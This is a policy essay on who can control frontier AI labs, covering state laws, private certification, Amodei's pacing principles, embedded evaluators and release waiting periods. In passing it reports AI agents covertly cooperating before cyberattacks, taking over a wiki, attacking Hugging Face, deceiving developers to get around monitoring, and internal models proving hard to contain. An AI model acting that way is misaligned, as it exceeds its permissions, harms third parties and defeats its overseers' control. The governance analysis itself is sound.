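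The filing of the previous month bears on Rosenbacke and colleagues' third question. It said that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's code contributions in September, and that each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Someone who spent 20 minutes a day checking a colleague's code in 2024 would now need

20 × 45 = 900 minutes,

or 15 hours, to check the same share at the same speed.

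A federal order led Anthropic to disable two models within hours. Rosenbacke and colleagues overlook this government power when they write that, at most laboratories, outsiders can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. However, the order came after the models' release and left Anthropic free to go on building others. It is also hard to know what would prompt another order. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI and then decided not to publish it.

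### What the state laws authorise

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and refrain from punishing employees who warn of serious danger. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027. The RAISE Act imposes similar duties but requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of these companies, beginning in 2028.

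These laws give officials and the public information about deployment, and the audits provide some of the independent checking that institutional control needs. None of the laws requires a licence to train or release a model, or gives an official a general power to block training or release. New York came closest when its legislature passed a bill in 2025 that would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban.

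California can fine a developer for breaking its own published framework, so the company chooses the standard that the state enforces. The fine is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million a year.

The duty to report is also narrower than it sounds. California counts a loss of control as a critical incident if it causes death or injury, and the OpenAI agents are not known to have caused either. It also counts a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, but only if the episode shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents may well have met that description, but OpenAI would have been the first to judge whether they did, and companies do not always tell the public promptly. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, notes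 that OpenAI apparently knew many months before the news came out that its agents had taken over an old German-language wiki.

Lawsuits can make companies pay for harm, but they don't give anyone the power to prevent it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that government authorise private bodies to certify AI companies that volunteer. Certified companies would be protected from lawsuits over what customers did with their models. Competing certifiers could adapt faster than a single agency, though they might also compete by being lenient, which Ball includes safeguards against. Tucker and colleagues want more liability, but the two proposals conflict less than they appear to. Ball's protection would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because no customer told the agents to carry it out.

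Under Ball's plan, a company could refuse certification and continue training. He defends this modest approach by arguing that nobody can achieve absolute control over AI development, and that governance should aim for "a modicum of order".

### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Some leaders and employees of these companies want somebody to have the power to slow them down. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports on an open letter from employees in July. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that the four biggest laboratories took nine hours to endorse the slower pace that Amodei called for in September.

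Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) followed in November with five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier as a whole. He opposes a general pause because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely if they go slowly enough. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that he also suggested letting the government block training or releases.

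| Measure | Kind of control it supplies |
|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Information for whoever holds deployment control |
| Testing and auditing | Help with operational control, by finding faults; no power to stop |
| Evaluators working inside the company | Earlier information and some independence; no power to stop |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next | Deployment control over the company's own use of its model |
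| Government power to block training or releases | Deployment control held by an outsider |

Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who have access much like an employee's. Amodei has compared them to bank supervisors. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a bank does not pay its supervisor, and that everyone knows which steps follow an ignored warning, ending with an order the bank must obey. They propose paying evaluators from a common fund and letting them halt a few listed actions, such as starting a very large training run or letting agents operate outside a sealed test. A contract could set up this arrangement before any law did, although a company facing an expensive stop might withdraw from the contract. Evaluators would also have to be willing to use their powers. Swiss supervisors had worried about Credit Suisse for years but never took the final step before the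 bank collapsed in 2023.

The waiting period would work somewhat like the delayed neutrons in a reactor, by setting a minimum time between generations. Suppose that a model could build its successor in 30 days, and that each generation was 1.5 times as capable by some measure. (These numbers are invented.) In a year of twelve generations, capability would grow by a factor of

1.5¹² ≈ 130.

With a 60-day wait, each generation would take 90 days. There would be about four in a year, and the factor would be

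1.5⁴ ≈ 5.

With a 60-day wait for each new model, a company could complete only about six generations a year, even if building each one took an hour. But a company could try to avoid the wait to get ahead of its competitors, whereas a reactor cannot run without its delayed neutrons. The company could keep working with its older model in the meantime or, if the rule covered only much stronger models, divide one large step into several small ones. The rule also achieves little unless somebody spends the 60 days checking the model and has the right to extend the wait.

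David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. The charge seems partly justified for the parts of the plan that cost every company about the same. If audits and assessments cost $20 million a year, that is 4 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but 0.04 per cent for one that earns $50 billion. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that large laboratories absorb such costs most easily.

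Sacks's charge of capture fits a speed limit less well, because whoever has the strongest model must wait before using it, which gives rivals time to catch up. Anthropic would give up some of its lead unless the rules let it define what counts as a much stronger model. This suggests that a practical test for capture is to check who writes the thresholds. A company can have selfish reasons for supporting a good rule, so the charge does not by itself show that this one is bad.

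*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for the proposals outside Anthropic. Other AI companies have been more supportive, at least in public. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day. OpenAI's leaders want laboratories to prove their safety measures before building more capable systems. Congress has passed little so far. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), the prospects for legislation should improve when Democrats take over both houses in January, although the White House may still resist.

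Until a law passes, each company, like each country in the racing example, can want a limit for everyone and still have little reason to slow down alone.

### Keeping the strongest models inside

A company can decide alone not to release a model. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and these have been hard to contain in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others say training should stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

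An owner that withholds a model is controlling its deployment. This protects against misuse by customers and keeps hospitals and power companies from depending on a system that may prove unreliable. But it does not improve operational control. The incidents of 2026, for example, happened during tests. A company that keeps a model for internal use will also want it to write code and do research, with access to the computers used to build the next model.

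Secrecy also makes an internal model harder for outsiders to judge, because security researchers can't probe it. Defenders elsewhere can't use it to prepare for models of similar strength. Keeping the most capable systems internal would also give a few people exclusive use of them, which Davidson and colleagues describe as one route to a coup. An on-site evaluator would help with both problems, especially one with the power to halt work.

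Rules that apply only at release could make matters worse, because the stricter they are, the more a company gains by keeping its best model for private use. California partly addresses this by requiring large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from internal use. Ball would regulate the company rather than the model, so that oversight covered everything the company built, whether for its own use or for sale. A limit on training would apply even earlier, before the model existed.
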